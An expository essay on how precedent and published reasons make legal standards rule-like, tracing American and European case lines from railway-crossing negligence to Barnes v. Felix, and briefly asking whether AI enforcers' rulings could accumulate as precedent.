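# How precedent and published reasons turn legal standards into rules, and whether AI decisions could do the same

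## What rules, standards, precedents and reasons are

Many laws state rights and duties in open terms. The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", and family courts in most American states must decide custody in "the best interests of the child". A police officer or a divorcing parent can learn little from these phrases about what a court will decide. Courts work out what such terms require one dispute at a time, and some terms come to work, in part, much like precise instructions. This happens largely because courts treat past decisions as binding and publish the reasons for new ones.

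The practices of following precedent and publishing reasons developed among human judges. A newer question is whether an AI enforcer's rulings could build up in the same way. An AI enforcer is an AI system that rules on whether someone respected a right or a procedural guarantee, and whose rulings take effect rather than serving as advice that an official may ignore.

### Rules and standards

A driver on a road with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour knows before setting out what the law demands. Where the law says only "no faster than is reasonable", the driver has to guess what a judge will later make of the rain, the traffic and the bends. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, takes the speed limit as his example of a rule and the reasonable speed as his example of a standard. The economist and law professor Louis Kaplow put the difference down to timing. In a passage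 of his *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, quotes, Kaplow described a choice about how much of a command to resolve in advance and how much to leave to the authority that enforces it. So a rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers mostly fix before anyone acts, and a standard is one whose content the decider mostly settles afterwards. (Kaplow's own interest was in which form costs less, and that turns largely on how often the same situation comes up.)

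Timing distinguishes rules from standards better than simplicity does. Korobkin imagines a law that gives custody to the mother unless she is addicted to drugs. The exception complicates the law, but it remains a rule because parents can still look up in advance who would get custody. Breadth is also a separate matter from whether a law is a rule or a standard. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, points out that "insect" covers trillions of creatures with few borderline cases, whereas "heroism" covers very few acts, most of them open to argument.

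Rules and standards are the two ends of a scale, and plenty of law sits between them. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, the court refused to enforce contract clauses that excuse a service provider's negligence where they offend public policy. That test alone would be nearly a pure standard. But the court also listed six characteristics that bear on the answer, which moved the test only partway towards a rule, because the list didn't show how much weight each one carried. A law can also move along the scale after it is written, even if its wording stays the same. If judges keep excusing speeding drivers for unpredictable reasons, a speed limit of 65 becomes more like a standard.

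A law's place on this scale determines how much freedom the people applying it have. The Sixth Amendment promises Americans a "speedy" trial. South Africa's post-apartheid constitution requires the police to bring an arrested person before a court within 48 hours, with a further provision for weekends and other days when courts do not sit. According to Schauer, the South African drafters were specific because mostly the same police officers, prosecutors and judges who had served apartheid would apply the new constitution, and the drafters did not trust them to decide what was "reasonable".

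### Precedent

A precedent is a past decision that later deciders must follow, distinguish or overrule. This obligation separates precedent from ordinary learning. In Schauer's example, a cook whose egg came out well after six minutes yesterday boils today's egg for six minutes too, but only because six minutes works. A judge who adopts the ruling of a court in another state because she finds it convincing is doing the same thing. A judge who follows a precedent does so because the earlier decision exists, even if she thinks it was wrong. Individuals seldom treat their own past choices this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* observes, while institutions do it all the time.

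In common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, lower courts must follow the decisions of higher ones. An American federal district court, for example, follows the court of appeals for its region, which follows the Supreme Court. Courts must also follow their own earlier decisions, though less strictly, under a doctrine that lawyers call *stare decisis*. Most cases set no precedent, because the parties agree on the law and dispute only what happened.

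When a court answers a legal question, the part of its decision that binds later deciders is the holding. Its other remarks are *dicta*. The holding can be hard to identify because the facts and the result alone do not reveal it. Suppose a manufacturer has to compensate someone who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposing snail in the bottle. That could be a decision about beverages, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure people if its maker is careless. The court's wording usually settles how broad the holding is. When the Supreme Court limited libel suits in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, it described Mr Sullivan, a police commissioner, as a "public official", so the case governed suits by public officials of every kind. If the opinion had said "police official", it would have been open to argument whether the decision covered a libelled tax inspector.

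*Thinking Like a Lawyer* is rather sceptical about the line between holding and dicta. Any reason a court gives is broader than the case required, so in a sense all reasons are dicta, and judges often seem to apply the label to whatever they would prefer not to follow. Even so, a lawyer who has to explain away a higher court's words starts at a disadvantage.

Distinguishing means declining to follow a precedent because the new case differs from it in a relevant way. In 1889 New York's highest court held, in *Riggs v. Palmer*, that a man who had murdered his grandfather could not inherit under the grandfather's will, since nobody should profit from his own wrong. Decades later a man who had helped kill Rasputin sued the broadcaster CBS in New York for invading his privacy with a television film about the murder. CBS cited *Riggs*, and the trial court accepted that it was bound by that decision.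 But it refused to dismiss the suit, because the plaintiff's wrong had no direct connection with the money he sought.

This freedom has limits, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a case about trusts. A court rules that a person must give property back if it was (i) trust property, (ii) transferred in breach of the trust, and (iii) not paid for. In a later case all three conditions hold, but the recipient has also (iv) relied on the property to her disadvantage, for instance by using it as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it, but its ruling must retain conditions (i) to (iii), add (iv), and be consistent with the result of the first case. The ruling is consistent because the first recipient had not relied on the property. Reliance here is a factor, a type of fact that counts for one side whenever it is present. Philosophers disagree over whether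 what binds in such cases is a rule, an underlying principle or a balance struck between reasons.

Overruling ends a precedent's authority. A lower court cannot overrule a higher one. A court can usually overrule itself, but believing that the old decision was mistaken is not enough, since otherwise the old decision would never have bound anyone. The Supreme Court overruled *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which had allowed "separate but equal" facilities, because it had come to see a grave constitutional wrong. Practice varies between courts. Until 1966 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it could not overrule its own decisions.

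Most countries in continental Europe and Latin America have civil-law systems, in which the law starts from a code that the legislature enacts. In the official account, judges justify their decisions by the code, and an earlier judgment is at most a helpful illustration. Schauer calls this account more cartoon than reality. A single decision generally does not bind later courts, but a settled line of cases, which French lawyers call *jurisprudence constante*, carries weight. Once courts have repeatedly answered a question the same way, lawyers advise their clients on the assumption that courts will continue to do so, and a judge who departs from that answer can usually expect an appeal.

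### Statements of reasons

A statement of reasons is the written grounds that a decider gives for a decision. A common-law judgment contains one, along with an account of the facts, the legal question, the ruling on that question, and the result. Many legal decisions contain only the result, as a jury's verdict normally does.

Reasons matter to precedent because a reason is always more general than the thing it is a reason for. Someone who says she goes to the gym because it helps her lose weight has given a reason that applies to every other activity that would help her lose weight. A court that explains its decision likewise gives a reason that applies to cases it has not yet seen. Schauer treats this as much like making a promise, because people rely on the stated reason and the court commits itself, though not absolutely, to deciding later cases by it. American federal appeals courts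 avoid this commitment in many easy cases by issuing a short opinion for the parties alone, which under the courts' own rules does not have the force of precedent.

How much the next decider can learn from a decision depends on the kind of reason given for it. Coenen compares two courts that penalise the same driver. The first says that the driver exceeded 90 miles per hour and that nothing else matters. It considers hardly any of the facts, but it makes a precise rule for everyone. The second carefully weighs the speed, the road and the driver's whole conduct, and finds the driving unreasonable on balance. Its reasoning may be fairer to this driver, but the next driver learns very little from it.

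### How a standard becomes rule-like

Rulification is Frederick Schauer's word for the way people who apply a standard turn it into something like a rule. He wrote about it in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005). Coenen notes that Schauer mainly had deliberate acts in mind, as when judges fill in a vague standard with a three-part or four-part test. Coenen also uses the word for the slow, less deliberate build-up of decided cases, and credits the legal scholar Mark Rosen with first describing that build-up.

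His example is a fairground sign that reads "Must be mature enough to ride". A newborn clearly fails and a calm middle-aged adult clearly passes, but a ten-year-old cannot know whether they qualify. An adjudicator turns away a twelve-year-old, and another admits a thirteen-year-old who is otherwise much the same. If both decisions are binding, being a teenager now counts in a rider's favour. A later decision holds that anyone who jumps the queue is too immature to ride, whatever else is true of them. The sign's wording has not changed, but someone who has read the decisions can now predict most outcomes and could summarise the decisions as a short list of rules.

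Lower courts can make a higher court's standard more specific more easily than they can loosen its rule. When they make a standard more specific, they decide something the higher court left open. If the sign had said "at least five feet tall" and a lower court admitted a capable rider of four feet eleven, it would be contradicting its instructions, or would at least have to explain its decision. Coenen concludes that a system of precedent naturally tends to make law more specific, so a higher court that wants to keep its standard open has to say so.

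### What an AI enforcer would have to add

Most of the AI systems in question are language models, which developers train on text and which produce text, including decisions and the reasons offered for them. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts text well, and further training steers it towards the kind of answer its developers want. Whatever the model has learned about law is stored in those numbers, which nobody can read as they would a statute. When a case arrives, the operator gives the model the facts and written instructions, which may include the legal standard. The operator may also supply past cases from a case base, the set of past decisions against which someone checks a new one. The model then generates a ruling piece by piece, each piece depending on all the text so far. Ordinarily none of this changes the numbers, so the model has no record of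 its earlier rulings unless someone includes them in the text of the next case or trains the model on them.

Such a model might still decide like cases alike because it uses the same numbers each time, but that consistency would not be precedent. Korobkin illustrates the difference with a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. A court rules that an apartment without heating fails the test. If three more courts each consider the question afresh and agree, the law is still a standard, though a consistently applied one. If the second court instead relies on the first for the proposition that an unheated apartment is always uninhabitable, the standard has acquired a rule. Decisions accumulate, in the sense that matters for AI, if later ones must follow earlier ones, distinguish them, or come from a body that may overrule them. A model whose decisions are merely consistent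 is like the four independent courts, and a new version could decide differently without anyone having to explain why.

Decisions are checkable if an outsider can test whether later ones follow earlier ones. The outsider needs the decisions themselves, with enough of the facts and reasons to compare them. Language models add a difficulty, because a model's stated reasons may not reflect what produced its decision. Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which they do. If the reasons are unfaithful, an outsider can still compare the model's results with earlier cases, but may not be able to predict its next ruling from those reasons.

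A decision is contestable if a person affected by it can get it changed. Someone with the power to change it has to hear the objection, so a complaints form or an explanation, however good, is not enough on its own.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A tribunal that follows a secret file of its own rulings accumulates decisions that no outsider can check. An AI enforcer might publish every ruling and follow them all, yet give no one a way to reopen a bad one. The short opinions of the American appeals courts are public, and the loser can ask for further review, but those opinions do not bind the next panel. In practice, accumulation probably depends on contest more than these definitions suggest. If the twelve-year-old at the fairground cannot challenge the refusal, nobody hears the argument that might have distinguished her from the last twelve-year-old, and the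 case base never gains the decision that would have drawn a more precise line.

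## How courts turned particular standards into rules, and sometimes back

James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* in 1788 that even a skilfully drafted new law would stay more or less obscure until a series of "particular discussions and adjudications" settled its meaning. Coenen cites the passage to argue against the idea that the Constitution's open wording forbids judges to make it more specific. Five lines of cases, four American and one European, illustrate this process. In three of them, the court that had made the law more precise later loosened it.

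### Care at a railway crossing

The law of negligence makes people answer for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and in American courts a jury usually decides whether someone failed. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *The Common Law* (1881) that juries should not make this decision indefinitely, because the same situations recur and a judge who has presided over many trials learns what the community thinks of them. He predicted that such judges would increasingly decide for themselves what care requires, replacing the vague standard with specific rules of conduct.

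Forty-six years later Holmes tried to lay down one of those rules. Nathan Goodman was driving a truck over a railway crossing when a train killed him. A building had hidden the line from him until he was almost on it, and he had slowed to five or six miles an hour without stopping. His widow won before a jury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). Holmes wrote in the Court's opinion that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and get out to look. He accepted that juries generally decide questions of care, but he thought courts should settle the standard once and for all where it was clear.

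The rule lasted seven years, until *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934). A driver named Pokora had come to a crossing with four tracks in Springfield, Illinois, where boxcars on the first track hid the main line. He stopped, looked and listened, heard nothing, and drove on, and a passenger train hit him. The lower courts held that he had been careless as a matter of law, so no jury could find for him. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a jury to decide. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that a driver who walks to the track and finds it empty learns little, because a train may arrive while he walks back and starts the truck. Cardozo limited *Goodman* without overruling it, and noted that it had confused the federal courts and found only wavering support in the states.

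*Goodman* is arguably an unfair test of Holmes's prediction that judges would derive rules from the verdicts of many juries. As Cardozo observed, ordinary drivers did not get out of their vehicles at railroad crossings, so a duty to do so can hardly have reflected what the community expected of them.

### A lawyer at trial

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids American states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". *Rule Originalism*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, treats phrases like this as standards whose full scope nobody fixed when they were drafted. It claims that American judges fill in such phrases from precedent and changing social understanding, and turn to the original meaning mainly for provisions that look like rules. If so, judges have the most room to make new law through precedent when they apply constitutional standards.

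Smith Betts, an unemployed farm worker charged with robbery in Maryland, asked the court for a lawyer because he could not afford one. The judge refused because the county provided lawyers only in murder and rape cases. Betts questioned the witnesses himself, and the judge convicted him and sentenced him to eight years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Betts v. Brady* (1942). The majority held that due process entitled a poor defendant to a lawyer only if the lack of one made the trial fundamentally unfair, which courts had to judge from all the circumstances of the particular trial.

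For the next two decades, prisoners argued to the Supreme Court that their trials had involved special circumstances. The Court accepted a growing variety of them, including the defendant's youth, mental illness, a complicated charge and improper conduct by the judge. Then a Florida court refused Clarence Gideon's request for a lawyer when he was charged with breaking into a poolroom, and sentenced him to five years in prison. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the Court unanimously overruled *Betts* and required states to provide a lawyer for poor defendants facing serious charges. For minor charges, later decisions made the right to a lawyer depend on whether the defendant was actually sent to jail.

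The justices agreed on this result but gave different accounts of how the law had reached it. Hugo Black, who had dissented in *Betts* and now wrote for the Court, treated *Betts* as a mistake from the start and a break with earlier precedent. John Harlan, concurring, thought the case-by-case test had worn away. He could find no decision after 1950 in which the Court had looked for special circumstances and found none, and he concluded that a serious charge had itself become a special circumstance. On Harlan's account, the rule existed in the results of the cases for about a decade before any opinion announced it. This is the slow build-up Coenen describes, and a reader relying only on the wording of *Betts* would have missed it.

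### Forty-eight hours

Police may arrest someone without a warrant if they have probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. In Florida in the early 1970s, a prosecutor's charge was enough to keep an arrested person in jail, and a month or more could pass before a judge reviewed the grounds for the arrest. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a judicial officer to review probable cause "promptly after arrest". The Court left the procedure to the states and did not set a deadline.

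Riverside County in California combined this review with the suspect's first court appearance, which took place within two days, not counting weekends and holidays. Someone arrested late in the week could wait five days, or as many as seven over Thanksgiving. The federal appeals court for the region thought the limit was 36 hours. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the Supreme Court chose 48 hours by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, would have chosen 24. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained for the majority that *Gerstein*'s vague wording had not given counties enough guidance.

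The 48-hour limit determines who has to prove what, though no principle makes it 48 rather than 36. If the review comes within 48 hours, the arrested person must show that the delay was unreasonable, for instance because officers spent the time looking for evidence to justify the arrest. After 48 hours, the government must show an emergency or other extraordinary circumstance, which does not include a weekend. Courts therefore still apply a standard on each side of the limit, but counties can now plan around the number. South Africa's drafters, as described earlier, wrote the same figure into their constitution in advance. American courts took sixteen years to get from the word "promptly" to 48 hours, and during that time people waited in Californian jails for up to a week.

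### Searching a car after an arrest

Police who arrest someone may search that person without a search warrant. In *Chimel v. California* (1969), the Supreme Court decided how much else they may search. Officers had arrested a man at home for burgling a coin shop and then searched his entire house, including the attic and garage. The Court held that they could search only his person and the area "within his immediate control", where he might have grabbed a weapon or destroyed evidence.

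Lower courts found this hard to apply to cars. In *New York v. Belton* (1981), a state trooper working alone stopped four men for speeding, smelled marijuana, ordered them out of the car and arrested them. He then found cocaine in a jacket on the back seat. The Supreme Court reasoned that things inside a car are generally, if not always, within an occupant's reach, and that officers needed a rule they could follow on the roadside. It held that police who lawfully arrest someone in a car may search the whole passenger compartment and any containers in it.

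*Belton* had courts assume in every case something that is usually true, that an arrested person could reach the passenger compartment. Lower courts came to uphold searches even when the driver could not have reached anything in the car. Officers in Arizona arrested Rodney Gant for driving on a suspended licence, handcuffed him, locked him in a patrol car and only then searched his car, where they found cocaine. In *Arizona v. Gant* (2009) the Court, again by five to four, allowed these searches only if the arrested person can still reach the passenger compartment or the officers have reason to believe that the car contains evidence of the offence for which they made the arrest. The majority said it was rejecting a broad reading of *Belton*, but Justice Samuel Alito replied that it had in effect overruled *Belton*, after police had trained on it for 28 years.

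The law after *Gant* is still more specific than it was under *Chimel*. But *Gant* replaced a rule with a test that is partly a standard, because its second condition depends on what an officer had reason to believe.

### A lawyer at the police station

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 6 guarantees a fair trial. The court is not formally bound by its own judgments, though it departs from them only for good reason. So a line of its cases can show whether standards turn into rules where precedent is somewhat weaker than in American law.

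Yusuf Salduz was 17 when Turkish police arrested him over an unlawful demonstration. The law at the time gave suspects like him no lawyer during police questioning. He confessed and later withdrew the confession, but a court relied partly on it to convict him. In *Salduz v. Turkey* (2008) the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest panel, found a violation and held that suspects should have access to a lawyer from the first police interview unless the state can show compelling reasons in the particular case. Even when such reasons exist, a conviction that rests on incriminating statements made without a lawyer would in principle cause irreparable harm to the defence.

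*Ibrahim and Others v. United Kingdom* (2016) arose from the failed bombings in London on 21 July 2005. Police urgently questioned three suspects without lawyers to find out whether more attacks were coming. They interviewed a fourth man as a witness and kept questioning him without telling him his rights after he began to incriminate himself. The Grand Chamber found compelling reasons for questioning the first three men without lawyers, but none in the fourth man's case. It held that the lack of compelling reasons does not by itself make a trial unfair. A court must assess the trial as a whole, using ten listed factors that include the suspect's vulnerability and how the trial court used the statement. Where compelling reasons are lacking, the state has a heavy burden of showing that the trial was still fair. The United Kingdom did not meet that burden in the fourth man's case.

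Two years later, in *Beuze v. Belgium*, the Grand Chamber applied the same approach to a law that had kept lawyers out of police interviews altogether. Lawyers who had read *Salduz* as a nearly automatic rule now had to work with a presumption and a list of factors.

### The moves that recur

Courts used the same few methods in these lines of cases, though in no fixed order. Sometimes they let a single fact decide the issue, whatever else was true: the driver stayed in his truck, the police arrested someone in a car, or the defendant was poor and the charge was serious. They also adopted numbers or presumptions, which change who must justify what, listed factors, and made exceptions.

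Listing factors can move the law toward a rule or away from one. The special circumstances that courts recognised after *Betts* gave later defendants specific grounds to cite and helped lead to a rule. *Ibrahim* also produced a list, but that list replaced a stricter approach and made the outcome of the next case harder to predict.

Exceptions seem to have mattered most to whether a rule survived, though five histories are too few to do more than suggest this. *Riverside* had exceptions on both sides of the 48-hour mark from the start, so courts could handle unusual cases without changing the rule. *Goodman* had no exception for a driver whose walk to the track would be useless, and the Supreme Court had to cut the rule back as soon as such a case reached it. *Gideon* has lasted for more than sixty years with hardly any exceptions, perhaps because it requires the state to provide a lawyer,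 and having one rarely makes a trial less fair.

### Schauer's two claims

Frederick Schauer offered a psychological explanation for why standards become rules. In his article on rulification, he argued that people tend to dislike open choices and make themselves rules to escape them, sometimes by importing rules from elsewhere. The idea draws on research into "choice overload". Peat (2019), in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Interpretation of Standards*, summarises those studies as finding that people who face complex sets of options are less happy with what they choose, more likely to regret it and more likely to reverse it. He suggests that aversion to such choices may explain how the European Court of Human Rights interprets standards such as necessity and proportionality, particularly its habit of looking for a consensus among European states.

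The explanation is plausible, but the opinions offer a simpler one. In *Belton* and *Riverside* the justices said they were making rules to help troopers and county officials, who could not work with the standard. A judge who was comfortable with open choices would have had the same reason. Judges may not describe their own motives accurately, though. Both explanations could be true, and a history of published opinions can't separate them.

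Schauer also argues, in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), that rules come to resemble standards. People applying a rule try to avoid its worst results by adding exceptions, appealing to its purpose or reading its terms loosely. Meanwhile, people applying a standard make it more like a rule. If both things happen, a lawmaker's initial choice between a rule and a standard matters less than the long debate about them assumes, because the two forms become more alike.

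*Riverside* and *Gant* both ended up about there, as a rule with a standard inside it. *Gideon* fits less well, unless one counts the question of how good the lawyer must be, which has remained a standard. There is also a difference in who did what. In all three lines where the law became looser, the highest court loosened it. The lower courts had gone on applying *Goodman* and *Belton* even where the results looked strange. Coenen's point that a lower court can fill in a standard more easily than it can soften a rule would lead one to expect this. It suggests that convergence depends on having someone with the authority to loosen a rule and a route by which the awkward case can reach them. (Trial judges may also soften rules quietly, in ways that never produce a famous case.)

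### When a high court forbids the rules

Sometimes the highest court sees lower courts turning a standard into rules and orders them to stop. Coenen calls such an order a rule against rulification, and his main example is *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug-sniffing dog. The Supreme Court had held in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) that probable cause for a search means a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence, judged on all the circumstances. *Gates* had itself moved the law back towards a standard by discarding an earlier, more elaborate set of rules. In *Harris*, Florida's supreme court had to decide when a dog's alert was enough for probable cause. It required the state to produce the dog's training and certification records, an explanation of what they meant, the dog's record in the field, and evidence of the handler's experience. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed,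 objecting both to the particular list and to having a list at all.

Coenen finds similar instructions across American law. The Supreme Court has said that "specific guidelines are not appropriate" for judging whether a defence lawyer performed adequately. *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) concerned when a court should order someone to stop infringing a patent. The Supreme Court faulted one lower court in the case for a rule that made such orders too hard to get, and another for a rule that made them too easy to get.

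Lower courts do appear to follow the Supreme Court's ban on turning certain standards into rules. After *eBay*, at least three federal appeals courts dropped a presumption, long used in patent and copyright cases, that infringement causes irreparable harm, although the Supreme Court had not mentioned that presumption. A claims court refused to hold that a single flood can never amount to the government taking someone's land. Coenen is cautious about this evidence because a judge might cite the ban to support a result she had already reached.

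A ban on rulification cannot stop it entirely while decisions still set precedents, but the ban can slow it down. It discourages judges from resting a result on a single fact, and an opinion that weighs all the circumstances together gives later deciders much less guidance, as in Coenen's example of the speeding driver.

Coenen concludes that the Supreme Court should issue these bans "only sparingly", chiefly because they exclude lower courts from making law and deprive the Supreme Court of what it could have learned from them. He contrasts the dog cases with the question of when a jailhouse informant counts as a government agent, which the Court left open. Some appeals courts require police to have instructed the informant about the particular defendant, while others look at all the facts. If the Supreme Court takes up the question, it will have several worked-out answers to compare. The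 Florida court had noticed problems that recurred across dog cases, such as the lack of a common certification standard and poor records of the dogs' mistakes. A judge who must decide every case on its own facts has less reason to look for such problems.

Coenen's point about transparency bears most directly on whether outsiders can check decisions. A judge who hears dozens of dog cases will probably form rules of thumb, perhaps trusting one training agency's certificates and doubting another's. If rules are forbidden, she has good reason not to mention them. She will write that she considered all the circumstances, and neither the parties nor an appeals court will learn what decided the case. Coenen thinks bans on rules also make the law look more uniform than it is, because every court recites the same test while similar cases come out differently.

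There is also a good case for forbidding courts to turn a standard into rules, and Coenen presents it fairly. Rules fit some cases badly. If courts decide that driving above 70 miles an hour is always unreasonable, a doctor driving 85 to an emergency is in the wrong. A ban on such rules protects her. It also leaves the decision with the trial judge, who heard the evidence, and stops appeals courts from controlling that judge through general pronouncements. The argument is most convincing where a lower court's rule was sensible but went wrong when applied rigidly. Coenen's example is *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), on when an invention is too obvious to patent. The Supreme Court praised the insight behind the lower court's test and objected only to making it mandatory.

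*Harris* was a less clear ban on turning the standard into rules. The Supreme Court rejected Florida's checklist, but it also said that certification or a recent training course can be enough to trust a dog, that controlled tests are better evidence than field records, and that a judge should find probable cause if the defence does not contest the state's proof of reliability. A lower court that treated one agency's certificate as conclusive would be following this guidance and breaking the ban at the same time. Coenen advises lower courts to assume that they may make rules unless the Supreme Court has clearly forbidden it. If they guess wrong, a broad ruling is likely to attract the Supreme Court's attention and get a clear answer, whereas a narrow one leaves the confusion in place.

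Banning lower courts from making rules sometimes helps people claiming rights and sometimes hurts them. The ban in *Harris* helped the police, and the one in the flooded-land case helped property owners. Coenen mentions that lower courts could be allowed to make rules in favour of people claiming a right but required to consider all the circumstances before rejecting a claim. He has not seen any court try this.

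### Two seconds on a Texas highway

The most prominent recent example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). On 28 April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Felix told him to get out, Barnes opened the door but restarted the engine. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, unable to see inside, fired twice and killed Barnes. He fired the first shot two seconds after stepping onto the sill.

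The Fourth Amendment allows only reasonable force, and the Supreme Court had long told judges to assess reasonableness on the totality of the circumstances. In an earlier case, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, acknowledged this test but said that it had "narrowed" the test for deadly force. Judges were to ask only whether the officer was in danger at the moment of the threat that led him to shoot. *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Fifth Circuit’s “Moment of the Threat” Doctrine*, a note by Weil, a law firm that had filed a brief on the Barnes side, reports that the same test prevailed in the Second, Fourth and Eighth Circuits.

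The lower courts' handling of the case shows how strongly such a rule can bind judges. The trial judge said that a fuller examination might have helped, but that precedent obliged him to consider only the two seconds. On appeal, Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote the opinion ruling for Felix, then a separate one explaining that the rule was inconsistent with Supreme Court decisions and that he would otherwise have found the shooting unreasonable. His published reasons gave the Barnes family an argument to take to the Supreme Court.

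All nine justices rejected the Fifth Circuit's rule. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the inquiry into force "has no time limit", since earlier events can make a suspect's later conduct look threatening or harmless. She pointed to a 2014 decision in which the Court had excused officers for shooting a driver whose car had almost stopped, largely because he had led them on a dangerous five-minute chase. Under the Fifth Circuit's rule, the chase would have been irrelevant.

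How much the decision forbids is less clear, which is the ambiguity Coenen complained of in *Harris*. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated that there is no "easy-to-apply legal test" for police force, which reads like a general ban on rules, but it struck down only a rule that excluded earlier events. A lower court could perhaps still hold that some fact is always enough to make a shooting unreasonable, provided that it has considered everything else first. The justices also declined to say whether it counts against an officer that he created the danger himself, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car. The lower courts had never reached that question because the rule stopped them from considering earlier events. While the rule was in force, it kept cases from developing the law on that question, a drawback of early rulification to weigh against the drawbacks of banning it.

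### What chosen histories leave out

These examples don't show how often standards turn into rules. Casebooks include *Gideon* and *Riverside* because they changed the law. When judges apply a standard for fifty years and it never becomes clearer, there is no landmark decision to include, and scholars seldom write its history. The Supreme Court also picks its cases, often because lower courts disagree, so its docket over-represents standards that somebody has tried to make specific. Coenen's catalogue has the opposite bias, because he looked for standards that the Court had kept open.

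Whether a standard appears to have become a rule also depends on where the history stops. A history of negligence written in 1930, or of car searches written in 2000, would have described a standard that had become a rule. It is also sometimes unclear which of two versions of the law is more specific. Coenen asks readers whether a firm height limit with an exception "where justice demands" is more specific than a softer presumption with no exceptions, and suspects they will disagree with each other.

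Even when courts have clearly moved from a standard to a rule, or back, the cause may be uncertain. Twenty years of decisions accumulated between *Betts* and *Gideon*, but the Court's membership and public attitudes to criminal justice also changed. Harlan's observation about the decade after 1950 is evidence that the decisions themselves contributed to the shift. It is hard to tell how much from a single line of cases, so some researchers have counted outcomes across hundreds of decisions instead.

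## Legal duties to give reasons and how they bind

No law required Judge Higginbotham to write the second opinion that helped the Barnes family at the Supreme Court. But American agencies, European Union institutions, courts across Europe and English planning inspectors must give reasons for at least some of their decisions. A reviewing court can set aside such a decision if the reasons are missing or inadequate.

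### Why a reason commits whoever gives it

Frederick Schauer explained how reasons affect later decisions in *Giving Reasons*, a 1995 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, and restated the argument in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. His argument starts from the point that a reason is more general than the decision it supports, as the gym example illustrated. When a court gives a reason for its reason, the second is more general still. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on contraceptives. The Court said that such bans invade privacy, rather than only that states may not ban contraceptives, so lawyers could then invoke privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception.

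A court that gives a reason for a decision commits itself to following that reason in later cases or explaining why it won't. In *New York v. United States* (1992), a dispute over radioactive waste, Justice O'Connor wrote that the federal government may not compel states to run a federal regulatory programme. Five years later the Court relied on that principle to strike down a law that made local police chiefs check the backgrounds of gun buyers.

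Courts do not always follow the reasons they have given. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) the Supreme Court stopped state courts from enforcing private agreements that kept Black buyers out of white neighbourhoods. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds only the state, but the Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own act once the state enforces it. Taken at face value, that reason would also have stopped the police from removing Black protesters from a segregated lunch counter for trespass. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* reports that the Court carefully avoided mentioning *Shelley* when those cases arrived in the 1960s. Critics may call this unprincipled, but no higher court could hold the justices to what they had written. An agency or a lower court is less free to ignore its own reasons, because a higher body may review them.

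Some moral philosophers reject the argument's starting point. They think a fact can favour an action in one case and count against it in another. For example, a crowd may be a reason to go to one party and a reason to avoid another. If they are right, giving a reason in one case implies nothing about later cases. Schauer's conclusion probably still holds, because he also bases it on people's reliance on what courts publish.

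### Reasons that commit nobody to much

A decision-maker can give reasons and still avoid most of the commitment to follow them in later cases, for example by making the reasons very narrow. In *Bush v. Gore* (2000), the Supreme Court stopped a recount in Florida, which settled the presidential election. It reasoned that counties were treating voters unequally by judging ballots under different standards. American counties often run elections differently, so this reason could have cast doubt on many other elections, but the majority said its consideration was "limited to the present circumstances".

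A court can give narrow reasons without being evasive, since it may sensibly decline to settle cases it cannot foresee. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the Supreme Court should routinely give narrow reasons. Schauer replied that a court that decides so few cases owes lower courts and officials more guidance.

Vague reasons cause a different problem, because a later judge can hardly contradict them. "Unreasonable in all the circumstances" is general, so it satisfies the first part of Schauer's argument, but it doesn't identify which circumstances mattered. A general reason commits a decider only if some later decision would be inconsistent with it.

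Boilerplate is text that a decider uses regardless of the case. Richard Fallon, in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, imagines a judge whose whole explanation is that the plaintiff wins because of *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 decision that established the courts' power to strike down laws. The judge cites a real precedent but doesn't explain why it decides the case. An agency that tells every applicant it "considered all the evidence" similarly doesn't explain its decision. As a rough test, if the decider could have put the same sentence in a decision that went the other way, nobody can hold the decider to it.

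### How much explanation the law demands

English courts judge whether reasons are adequate by the test in *South Bucks District Council v. Porter* (2004). Linda Porter, a Romany woman, lived without planning permission in a mobile home in the green belt, the protected land around cities where planning policy forbids most building. A planning inspector gave her permission to stay that applied only to her, mainly because she was in poor health and had no other site. The council complained that the inspector had not properly explained how much weight her years of unlawful occupation carried. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the House of Lords restored the permission.

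Lord Brown said that reasons can be brief. They must let the reader understand why the decision went as it did and what the inspector concluded on the "principal important controversial issues", and they must not leave substantial doubt about whether the inspector made a legal error. They should also let a disappointed developer judge the chances of a different proposal, and let opponents see how the policy behind a permission may affect later applications. A challenger wins only by showing that inadequate reasons caused substantial prejudice.

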